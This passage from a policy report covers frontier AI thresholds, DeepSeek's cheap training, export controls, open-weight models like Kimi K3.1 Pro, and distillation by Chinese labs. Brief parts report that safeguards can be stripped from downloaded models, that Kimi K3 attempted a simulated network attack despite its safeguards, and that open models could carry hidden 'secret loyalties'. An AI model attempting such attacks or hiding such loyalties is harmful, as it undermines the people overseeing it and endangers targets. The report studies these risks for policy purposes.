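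*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at the governor's request, takes a position between the two. It considers training compute the most attractive of the measures based on a model's cost, but for most purposes it recommends combining compute with other measures, such as the results of risk evaluations or a model's effects once people are using it. These are closer to what the public cares about, but are harder to measure and become available later.

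The European law's threshold is closest to a filter, because the Commission can add models that fall below it and exempt models that exceed it. In California, no official can bring a dangerous model under the law if it falls below the threshold. An early version of the bill let the state's attorney general adjust the definition, but legislators removed this power, according to the California Assembly's analysis. The Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature. It took public comments until June 2026, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. If a year passes between a recommendation and a new law, a sixfold efficiency gain over that year would make a threshold that was right at the start six times too high by the end.

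### Regulating companies instead of models

Some experts would set the threshold for companies rather than models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposes covering companies that spend very large amounts on AI research and development, and regulating how those companies manage risk as a whole. Many of the dangers come from what a company does rather than from any single model. For example, a company may store its models carelessly, use an unreleased one to speed up its own research, or let a few executives control it. Financial regulators already supervise banks as organisations as well as reviewing individual products.

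This approach fits the evidence about where the barrier now lies. A company that spends billions on experiments but keeps its final run below 10^26 would escape a compute threshold, but not a spending one. Michigan's House Bill 4668, for example, has no compute threshold and covers any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, according to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. The foundation, a libertarian think tank, would prefer states to share one definition, since a company operating nationally may otherwise have to follow different rules in each state.

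California's $500 million revenue test is partly a company rule, but revenue is a poor guide to capability in a young company. Sacra estimated that ten months after xAI reached the frontier, its own AI products were bringing in only about as much as the test requires. The law would also count X's revenue, because X is an affiliate of xAI. An independent start-up with the same products and chips might have fallen below the threshold. A spending rule would easily have covered both xAI and that start-up.

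Rules based on company spending miss a small developer with a dangerous specialised model, and they could cover a large firm that spends heavily on harmless AI. A company might split its research among several subsidiaries, so the law would have to add their spending together. The California report raised similar concerns about rules based on a developer's general size. Spending thresholds also become less useful if small companies can eventually do frontier research, though that would take longer than repeating a single training run whose methods are already known.

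California may soon go further. In November 2026 its government recommended baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing during training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). It also proposed powers to order an emergency shutdown and to cap recursive self-improvement. In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan updated the FRONTIER Act to treat recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Policy can still work on short timelines*, 2026). A company could pursue recursive self-improvement entirely in its own laboratories, with models it never releases, so rules on it have to cover internal research.

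It is still an open question who should be subject to these rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, lists this among the choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. Applying standards to every company would cover those models, but an audit that costs Anthropic a few hours' revenue could bankrupt a start-up. To avoid that, the state would have to match the duties to the danger of each model, which means testing models from many more developers than it monitors now.

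## DeepSeek in January 2025 and the response of American labs

In late December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a language model that came close to the best American ones on many tests. DeepSeek trained it with about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. A month later, the popularity of its next model, R1, set off a fall in Nvidia's shares that was the largest one-day loss of value for any company in US stock-market history. Many people concluded that the compute barrier had fallen. The episode provides some evidence on the race models' claim that a new competitor makes existing ones cut corners on safety.

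### A $5.6 million training run

DeepSeek priced the run in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024):

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Nvidia made the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, so that it could sell to China under American export controls. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s and finished pretraining in under two months.

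The $5.6 million covers only this final run, at a rental price DeepSeek assumed for the chips. DeepSeek states that the figure excludes earlier research and the experiments that tested the model's design, algorithms and data. It also leaves out salaries, because it counts only chip-hours.

The figure is plausible for what it covers. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas to V3's size and training data and predicts about 2.5 million chip-hours. That is close to the 2.8 million reported, so V3 followed the usual scaling laws.

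SemiAnalysis reported that DeepSeek had about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, which Anthropic's Dario Amodei valued at about $1 billion. Nobody outside the company has confirmed the number. If it is right, V3's final training run used about 4% of the chips, leaving the rest available for experiments and other work.

### How DeepSeek saved compute

The largest saving came from mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of a model for each token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, so it does about an eighteenth of the arithmetic of a conventional model of the same size. A component called a router sends each token to a few blocks of parameters, called "experts". If the router kept choosing the same experts, the chips holding the others would sit idle. Developers usually discourage this with a penalty during training, which can make the model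 worse. DeepSeek mostly replaced the penalty with a simpler correction. After each training step, it made overloaded experts slightly less likely to be chosen and underused ones slightly more likely.

DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit, which saves memory and speeds up the calculations. Its engineers kept the chips calculating while they exchanged data, which partly made up for the H800's slow connections. They also compressed the information the model stores about earlier tokens, which makes it cheaper to run.

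R1, released on 20 January 2025, added a second stage of training to V3 to improve its reasoning. The method, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes it, needs questions whose answers a program can check. The model writes 16 answers to each question, and the program gives each one a reward. Training then makes each answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

advantage = (answer's reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

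Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the model gets 4 of the 16 right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Nobody has to write out a worked solution. In an early version called R1-Zero, this training alone raised accuracy on an American mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek then used further training to make R1 more readable, helpful and harmless, and let anyone download it.

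### The fall in Nvidia's shares

DeepSeek's app became the most-downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store over the weekend of 25 January. On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, erasing $589 billion of its market value, according to The Edge Singapore. Shares in Broadcom, which also makes AI chips, also fell 17%.

Investors feared that AI companies would need fewer chips. But DeepSeek had published V3's cost a month earlier, so the news on the day Nvidia's shares fell was mainly how good and popular R1 was. In NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*, analysts at the investment firm Cantor called the fear of lower chip demand badly mistaken and expected the industry to want more compute.

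### Did American labs cut corners?

Sam Altman of OpenAI responded that evening. He called R1 impressive for its price, promised "much better models" and wrote, "we will pull up some releases", according to The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’*. This is the clearest evidence of racing pressure, because the head of a leading lab said it would move up releases while discussing DeepSeek, a new competitor.

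It is less clear which releases OpenAI brought forward. BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* suggested o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had already unveiled. A smaller version, o3-mini, came out on 31 January, roughly on the schedule Altman had given two weeks earlier. Deep Research, an OpenAI agent that searches the web and writes reports, followed on 2 February, but OpenAI published the agent's safety report only weeks later (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). That delay is consistent with a rushed launch, but the connection with DeepSeek is inferred from the timing.

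Politicians also used DeepSeek to argue for speed. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, wrote that R1 showed the race would be very competitive and that Trump had been right to revoke President Biden's executive order on AI safety. Sacks was justifying the decision after the fact. Trump had revoked the order on the day R1 came out, a week before the crash, so alarm over DeepSeek can't explain the decision.

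In April the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) attributes the report to eight people familiar with the tests. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers had been given six months for GPT-4 in 2023, and that one called the new schedule "reckless". It names Google, Meta and xAI as the rivals OpenAI was trying to stay ahead of. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) names DeepSeek, but it is a second-hand account, so the link between DeepSeek and the shorter testing is at best weakly documented.

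OpenAI had been testing faster before DeepSeek became a serious rival. Employees told the Washington Post in July 2024 that the company had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o into about a week that May. OpenAI's more reassuring explanation for shorter tests was that it had automated many of them to keep up with more frequent model updates. Automation could save time without making the tests worse, but the testers who complained evidently didn't think it had.

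Late safety reports were common that spring. Google's late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was short, despite promises the company made at the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024. Google appeared to add a longer report only in late June, according to Fortune (2025). Critics said Meta's card for Llama 4 was just as thin. Nolan and Kahn attribute the lapses to rivalry between large technology companies and to the new administration's lighter approach to regulation. They don't mention DeepSeek, so its influence on these delays is inferred too.

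### OpenAI's clause about rivals

On 15 April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The company wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It attached four conditions to this. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

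A reasonable argument for such a clause is that withholding a model that helps attackers protects few people if anyone can already download a similar one. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met the conditions, and if several developers adopted the same rule, the least careful could lower the standard for all of them. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said the clause foreshadowed a race to the bottom (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*).

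DeepSeek, which releases capable models openly and had done little to show that they were safe, fits the kind of rival OpenAI described, as does xAI. OpenAI named neither company, so the link is an inference, and Anthropic's original policy had contained a similar escape clause since 2023. OpenAI's wording may also change, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026.

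The clause came with other changes that have no obvious connection to a Chinese rival. OpenAI stopped testing models before release for their ability to manipulate people, and planned to handle that risk through usage rules and monitoring for misuse. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the update overall but objected that the framework no longer required tests of fine-tuned models, meaning models given extra training for a particular purpose.

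### How much of the pressure came from DeepSeek

The evidence that American labs were racing in early 2025 is much stronger than the evidence that DeepSeek caused the race. Most of the evidence of racing would make sense even if R1 had never existed, because Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI were already releasing competing models within weeks of one another. The pressure also continued long after R1's release. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that testers said they were getting far less time before releases, when the main competition was between American companies.

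OpenAI was still ahead when it promised to bring releases forward, so the episode is limited evidence about the race experiment described earlier, in which people who were behind tended to choose unsafe development. OpenAI's reaction fits Emery-Xu and colleagues' race model better. In that model, information is dangerous if it reveals that two rivals are closer than they thought, and R1 showed American labs that DeepSeek was closer than they had thought.

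The DeepSeek episode is also weak evidence for raising the compute barrier. Keeping DeepSeek out would have removed one source of pressure, but the labs named in most of the reports had all paid for frontier compute.

### Was the result a surprise?

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei argued that V3 was roughly what anyone following training costs should have expected. He estimated that the cost of training a model of fixed quality was falling about fourfold a year. American labs had trained models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet about a year earlier, so an equally good model should now cost a quarter as much to train. He thought V3 was worse than those models by a margin worth another factor of two, so an eightfold saving would have been on trend.

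Amodei said only that Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. If it cost $40 million, the trend would predict a cost of $5 million for V3's training run, slightly less than DeepSeek reported. If it cost $30 million, the prediction would be under $4 million. He concluded that V3 was on trend at best. He wrote that the difference this time was that a Chinese company had been the first to demonstrate the expected savings.

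He had less praise for R1, which he thought essentially repeated what OpenAI had done with o1, its first reasoning model. Labs had just begun to train reasoning models and were spending little on this stage of training, so an extra million dollars could bring a huge improvement. Several companies could briefly match one another if they had a strong model to start from. He expected this to end once the leaders spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the new stage.

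Amodei had an interest in playing down a competitor, and his argument depends on his own estimates of Sonnet's cost and V3's quality. The research group Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion from public data. It found that V3 matched or beat Meta's Llama 3 405B with about a tenth of the compute, and considered this an impressive example of a long-running trend.

Epoch AI put the usual efficiency gain at about threefold a year. At that rate, V3's tenfold saving over Llama should have taken about two years, but V3 came out only five months after the Llama model. Either DeepSeek was well ahead of the trend or Meta was behind it. The second explanation probably accounts for part of the gap, because Meta had used a conventional design without a mixture of experts.

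### Why spending went up

If models had become cheaper to train, AI companies seemed likely to buy fewer chips. Some defenders of heavy spending, including Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella, replied by citing the Jevons paradox, the observation that people sometimes use more of a resource when they learn to use it more efficiently. Epoch AI thinks the comparison is misleading. More efficient cars, for example, tend to reduce spending on fuel, because people don't drive enough extra miles to cancel out the saving.

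The effect of a lower price on total spending depends on how much more people buy. Suppose better algorithms halve the price of the work an AI system does. If customers then buy three times as much, total spending rises by 50%, but if they buy only 50% more, it falls by 25%.

Epoch AI gives two reasons to expect the first outcome. First, better algorithms make a very large training run more worthwhile because of the performance effect. DeepSeek's main innovations should also work in larger runs, so its richer rivals had a reason to build bigger models rather than save money. Second, if AI can replace other things that companies pay for, especially human labour, they will shift spending towards AI as its price falls. Compute spending had already risen more than a thousandfold during the deep-learning era, while algorithms improved quickly.

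Spending on AI may not keep rising. American spending on computers grew to about 1% of the economy by 2000 and then shrank as a share, perhaps because most people who wanted a computer had bought one. Epoch AI accepts that AI could follow the same path if models stopped gaining important new abilities. Once nearly everyone had a good enough chatbot, a more efficient one would only reduce running costs.

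So far, the investors who sold Nvidia's shares have been wrong about demand. Nvidia's revenue from data-centre computing was $33.8 billion in the quarter that ended in July 2025, 50% more than a year earlier, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. The capacity of the world's largest AI data centre doubled about every seven months after August 2024, according to data from Epoch AI, rising from the equivalent of 80,000 H100s that month to 200,000 in February 2025 and 300,000 in June.

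These figures show that cheaper training didn't lower the barrier at the frontier. A company with $6 million could come closer to the previous year's models, but the cost of having the best model kept rising. The figures don't prove that DeepSeek's methods raised spending, since OpenAI and its partners had announced Stargate, a $500 billion building plan, six days before the crash.

### What the export controls were meant to stop

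DeepSeek was also the first major test of a barrier based on nationality. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The first limits allowed Nvidia's H800, so Washington tightened them a year later to ban it. In January 2025 Nvidia could still sell China the H20, which is less useful for training but good at running models. SemiAnalysis reported that DeepSeek had a mixture of H800s, H20s and H100s. Selling H100s to China had been illegal since the first controls, so any that DeepSeek owned had probably been smuggled. Nvidia said DeepSeek's work complied fully with the controls.

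Amodei disagreed with the view that the controls had backfired by forcing Chinese engineers to economise. He didn't consider scarcity the main reason for DeepSeek's innovations, because its reported 50,000 chips were within a factor of two or three of what he thought the main American labs had. He also didn't think the controls had ever been meant to keep out a few tens of thousands of chips, since a company might hide $1 billion of purchases but would struggle to hide $100 billion.

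He expected that AI smarter than almost all humans would require millions of chips and arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China couldn't get that many chips, the United States and its allies would have such AI to themselves, at least for a while, and might turn that lead into a lasting one. He wanted this outcome because he feared what an authoritarian government would do with equally powerful AI. People who worry about AI-enabled coups would also want to know who controlled the systems in the winning countries.

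Export controls can relieve only some of the pressure on American labs to hurry. They may lengthen the American lead over China, and in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a leader can take more safety precautions when its lead is longer. But the controls don't widen the gaps between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so as long as those three are close together, each still has a reason to hurry, however far behind DeepSeek is.

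### China's position in late 2026

The hardware gap is now very large. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI examined one of China's largest AI data centres, which the chipmaker Huawei built in Inner Mongolia. They used satellite images to identify the cooling equipment on its roofs, estimated how much power the buildings could use, and combined that estimate with Huawei's chip sales. They concluded that about 113,000 Huawei chips were running there, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, or about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

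The estimate has a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. The comparison is also between single sites, not countries, and two other Chinese data centres may be as large or slightly larger. But Horinger isn't likely to catch up soon. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will have the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028.

Even so, 7% of the largest site is a lot of compute. At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, 81,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 36 days, or repeat V3's training in little more than a day. Huawei's chips would probably take longer in practice, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented, according to Epoch AI. So even if the export controls keep China from matching the largest American clusters, it could still train models that American law would class as frontier models.

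China's main shortage is chips. Huawei will produce roughly a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). One cause is a lack of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in memory supply to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, but its advantage in computing power per unit of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold over the same period. In September 2026 Huawei shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide because it couldn't meet demand at home (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

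Electricity is easier for China to get. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes how China's rapid construction of power plants could help it narrow the gap with the US. Plentiful power makes it more practical to use many inefficient chips in place of fewer good ones, if Huawei can make enough chips. DeepSeek is planning a gigawatt-scale cluster of Huawei chips, according to *Huawei Ascend 950DT* (Gerke).

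Better algorithms alone probably can't close the gap. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu, combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that a tenfold disadvantage is too large for clever engineering to overcome, because rich labs can hire excellent researchers, run more experiments and copy whatever their rivals publish. DeepSeek's openness made such copying easier. Training on a stronger model's outputs favours labs that are behind more, but Epoch AI guesses that even this narrows the gap only severalfold.

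Chinese companies can also use foreign chips without importing them. In October 2026 ServerNews, a Russian technology site, relayed a South China Morning Post estimate that remote access to data centres abroad would give China the equivalent of one million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about twelve times the capacity of Horinger. Much of China's compute barrier therefore depends on whether foreign cloud companies will rent their chips to Chinese customers.

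## Open-weight releases and distillation as ways round the barrier

A company that can't get enough chips to train a frontier model may still be able to use someone else's. If a developer publishes a model's weights (its parameters), anyone can download and run it. Distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, gets round only part of the barrier, because the developer still needs a capable model to start from.

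### Expensive to train, cheap to copy

A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train, but *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that the finished model can run on a cluster of a few. It only needs enough memory to hold its parameters and enough computing power to serve its users.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in autumn 2026, is an unusually large open-weight model, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to four bits per parameter, it takes up about 1.4 terabytes, as 问舟 (2026) reports in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. That is too big for a home computer, but a one-gigabit connection could download it in a little over three hours. Eighteen H100 chips, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, could hold the model, and three standard eight-chip servers would leave some room for users' text. At the November 2026 price, those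 24 chips rent for about $75 an hour.

K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion parameters for each token, which takes roughly 2 × 10^11 FLOP. If the 24 chips ran at 4% utilisation, a tenth of the rate assumed earlier for training, they could generate about 4,600 tokens a second, enough to run some 450 copies at once at ten tokens a second each. A criminal gang or a university department could do a lot with 450 copies, though a frontier developer could run many thousands. Compute therefore still limits how widely someone can use a downloaded model and prevents most users from training the next one.

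An open-weight release greatly shortens the wait for everyone else. In the earlier example of falling training costs, a research group with $1 million waited 46 months to train a model that a company with $1 billion could train immediately. If another developer releases the weights of a similar model after three months, the group waits only those three months.

### Three releases

The table compares K3.1 Pro with two earlier releases. The last column counts only the chips needed to hold the parameters.

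| Model | Weights published | Training compute | Size of weights | H100s to hold them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | About 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 405 GB at 8 bits per parameter | 6 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP | About 61 GB | 1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | November 2026 | Not published | 1.4 TB at 4 bits per parameter | 18 |

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, using up to 16,000 H100s. Renting the GPUs for the final run would cost about $83 million at November 2026 prices. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained in an open letter that he didn't want the company's products to depend on a competitor's closed model the way its apps already depended on Apple's rules. Meta didn't sell access to its models, so it lost less by giving one away than OpenAI would have. Zuckerberg also argued that open models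 would spread power more widely, and that they would be safer because more people could examine them.

Before the release, Meta tested whether the model would help people plan cyberattacks or make chemical and biological weapons, and found that it gave them no significant advantage over working without it. Meta also published Llama Guard, a separate model that filters harmful requests and answers. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can remove its safeguards, including such a filter.

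Other companies built on Meta's work. Nvidia, for example, turned Meta's 405-billion-parameter model into a smaller one that was better at reasoning. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted an earlier Llama model. Meta called this unauthorised but couldn't withdraw the model. Meta later stopped publishing the weights of its best models. Epoch AI lists Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026, as available only through the company's own service.

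In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. Shortly after DeepSeek released R1, Sam Altman had said that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history over open models. At the launch of gpt-oss, OpenAI said it wanted people around the world to build on American models, including organisations that couldn't afford closed models or couldn't send their data to another company.

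OpenAI removed some material about dangerous weapons from its open model's training data. It also trained the model further to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, as an attacker might, and found that even this version did not reach the "high" risk level in its safety framework. This is a better test for an open model than testing only the published version, because it measures what someone else could turn the model into. But it can't cover every future training method, and OpenAI can't withdraw the model if someone finds a more effective one.

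OpenAI's release of gpt-oss probably added little to what people could already download. In Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests into one score, gpt-oss-120b scored 140.8. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, a Chinese open-weight model trained with almost the same amount of compute, had scored 145.8 less than two weeks earlier. Later that August, the security company ESET found ransomware that used the smaller version of gpt-oss to write its attack scripts. It turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University, but a criminal could have built the same thing, and OpenAI couldn't have cut off their access to the model by closing an account.

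### Moonshot's attempt to remove hacking skills

Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, about eleven days after launching the model. According to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company started from its previous model, Kimi K3, and added a lot more post-training. It did not disclose the training compute.

As a rough lower estimate, pretraining K3.1 Pro took about 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP if Moonshot used 14.8 trillion tokens, as many as DeepSeek used for V3. Pretraining alone would have needed about 160 trillion tokens to reach the American state threshold of 10^26 FLOP, so the model may be below it, depending on how much compute Moonshot used after pretraining.

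Moonshot found that the model got better at hacking as post-training continued, although no one had intended this. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced the skill to security material in the general training data and security tasks among the model's training exercises. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks. It then compared two versions on an internal test in which the model had to write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel.

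| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro without the removals | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, another open-weight model | 85.7% |

These scores come from Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The removals doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but took away only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. To make a model no better at hacking than its predecessor, a developer would have to do much more, and might lose some useful coding ability.

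According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By Moonshot's own measurements, K3.1 Pro trailed DeepSeek's open model and closed models that had been public for at least three months. Moonshot also argued that open models let more organisations find flaws in their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review.

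It is too early to know much about how people will use K3.1 Pro, but customers adopted earlier Kimi models quickly. Fortune (2026) reports that the American coding start-up Cursor used Kimi to help build its agent, and that the delivery company DoorDash gave simpler work to Kimi K2.6. Soon after its weights came out, K3.1 Pro ranked first among open models and thirteenth overall on Agent Arena, which scores models on how well they do real users' tasks.

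### How far behind open models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high on a combined index. By this measure, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when Meta published it, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind. The count continues after release, so K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and had fallen 93 days behind by 3 December, 29 days later. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

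Other general measures give similar answers. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and late May 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete. The length closed models can manage doubles about every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can:

2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

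Mozilla puts the doubling time for open models at 3.9 months. If open and closed models both kept improving at their current rates, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But open models' progress may slow as the gap closes, especially if they are learning from the closed models.

Open models are further behind at hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two of them on individual hacking tasks and on longer attacks against simulated company networks. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. More recently, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, was the best open model on Epoch AI's hacking index.

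A model that is only a few months behind can still be much less capable. UK AISI and CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step simulated attack, while the best American models completed 28.5. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack. The institutes tested K3 before Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, so the current difference may be smaller.

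All these estimates compare public models. A frontier developer may have a better model internally for months before releasing it, so the gap in access to the best AI may be wider than the gap between public models. The gap between public models matters more for estimating when criminals will get a capability, while the gap that includes unreleased models matters more for judging how much power a developer has over everyone else.

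### How distillation works

The original form of distillation uses the stronger model's probabilities as well as its answers. Suppose the stronger model, or "teacher", has to continue the words "She stroked the". It might give "cat" a probability of 60%, "dog" 35% and "car" almost nothing. A smaller "student" model learns by minimising

loss = −Σ p(w) × log q(w)

where p(w) is the teacher's probability for each possible next word w, and q(w) is the student's. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match. An ordinary training text that continued with "cat" would treat "dog" and "car" as equally wrong, so the student learns more from the teacher's probabilities than from the text alone.

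A competitor can train its own model to imitate a closed model's written answers to many questions, even though companies that sell access to closed models usually don't reveal all the models' probabilities. This can be much cheaper than paying experts to write solutions or letting a model find them by trial and error.

Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. Some also use other companies' open models, with permission. Fortune reports that Thinking Machines, an American lab, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model, Inkling. The dispute is about Chinese companies that collect answers from closed American models in breach of the model owners' terms.

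### The accusation of September 2026

In a joint cybersecurity advisory in September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale. The companies were DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies alleged that since at least late 2024 the companies had taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly hid their identities by sending requests through cloud companies, resellers and a grey market of intermediaries.

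Forkast reports that the White House accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Anthropic's Fable model. In 2025, DeepSeek denied deliberately training R1 on OpenAI's answers but acknowledged that web text in its training data could include some.

The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". Reuters reported in November 2026 that an American official considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, attributed her company's progress to a shortage of compute, which she said had forced it to concentrate on basic research and efficiency. Both sides have an interest in their explanations, since American officials want support for tighter controls and Moonshot wants credit for its engineering.

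The quantities are consistent with both explanations. Ten billion tokens would be less than 0.1% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek pretrained V3, so copied answers can't have replaced the general training that takes most of the compute. But V3's post-training took only 0.2% of the chip-hours used to train it, and a small set of very good answers can make a big difference at that stage. At an assumed $50 per million tokens, ten billion would cost $500,000, while a 10^26-FLOP training run costs more than 400 times as much.

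By Raschka's dates, Claude Fable 5 had been public for about five weeks when Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in mid-July, so Fable's answers could have influenced only the last part of K3's training. Moonshot could have used earlier American models before then.

The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why K3 was weak at hacking. American developers restrict hacking requests, which would leave a competitor with fewer good answers to copy. After more post-training, K3.1 Pro did much better on Moonshot's own hacking test. This is consistent with Moonshot's claim that it developed the skill itself, but the training data could still have included copied answers.

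Distillation probably helps Chinese developers match new capabilities in American models sooner, while their own compute and research determine how good a model they can start from. Epoch AI's estimate in the previous section that copying narrows a compute disadvantage only severalfold supports this view. If so, stopping distillation would delay Chinese developers but would not entirely prevent them from catching up. American labs might try to stop distillation by hiding more of their models' reasoning or limiting access, which would make those models harder for outside researchers to study.

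Releasing the weights of a distilled model gives other developers whatever capabilities it gained through distillation. An American company can close the account of someone copying its model, but once the copier publishes the new model's weights, other developers can learn from that model without an account.

### The case for open weights

Safety researchers who want to trace how a model reaches an answer, or change part of it and see what happens, need its weights and can't do this work through a chat window. AISI does some of its research of this kind on open models. A closed developer could let researchers work with its weights, but it would choose the researchers and could end the arrangement if it disliked their findings.

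Open weights also make users less dependent on a few companies. AISI points out that an organisation can adapt an open model, run it without sending data to its developer, and rely on it not changing or disappearing. Mozilla gives the examples of a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava diseases with a model that works offline on a phone.

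This independence would help against the coup scenarios described earlier. If courts, newspapers and opposition parties can run capable models themselves, a developer can't deprive them of AI by closing their accounts. They would still run far fewer copies than the developer, and their models would be several months behind. Outsiders could also search an open model for secret loyalties, though they might fail to find them.

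The published files allow less scrutiny than the word "open" implies. None of the sixteen notable open releases that Mozilla examined included all the training-data information that the usual definition of open-source AI requires. Researchers can test how such a model behaves, but they often can't find out which training data produced that behavior.

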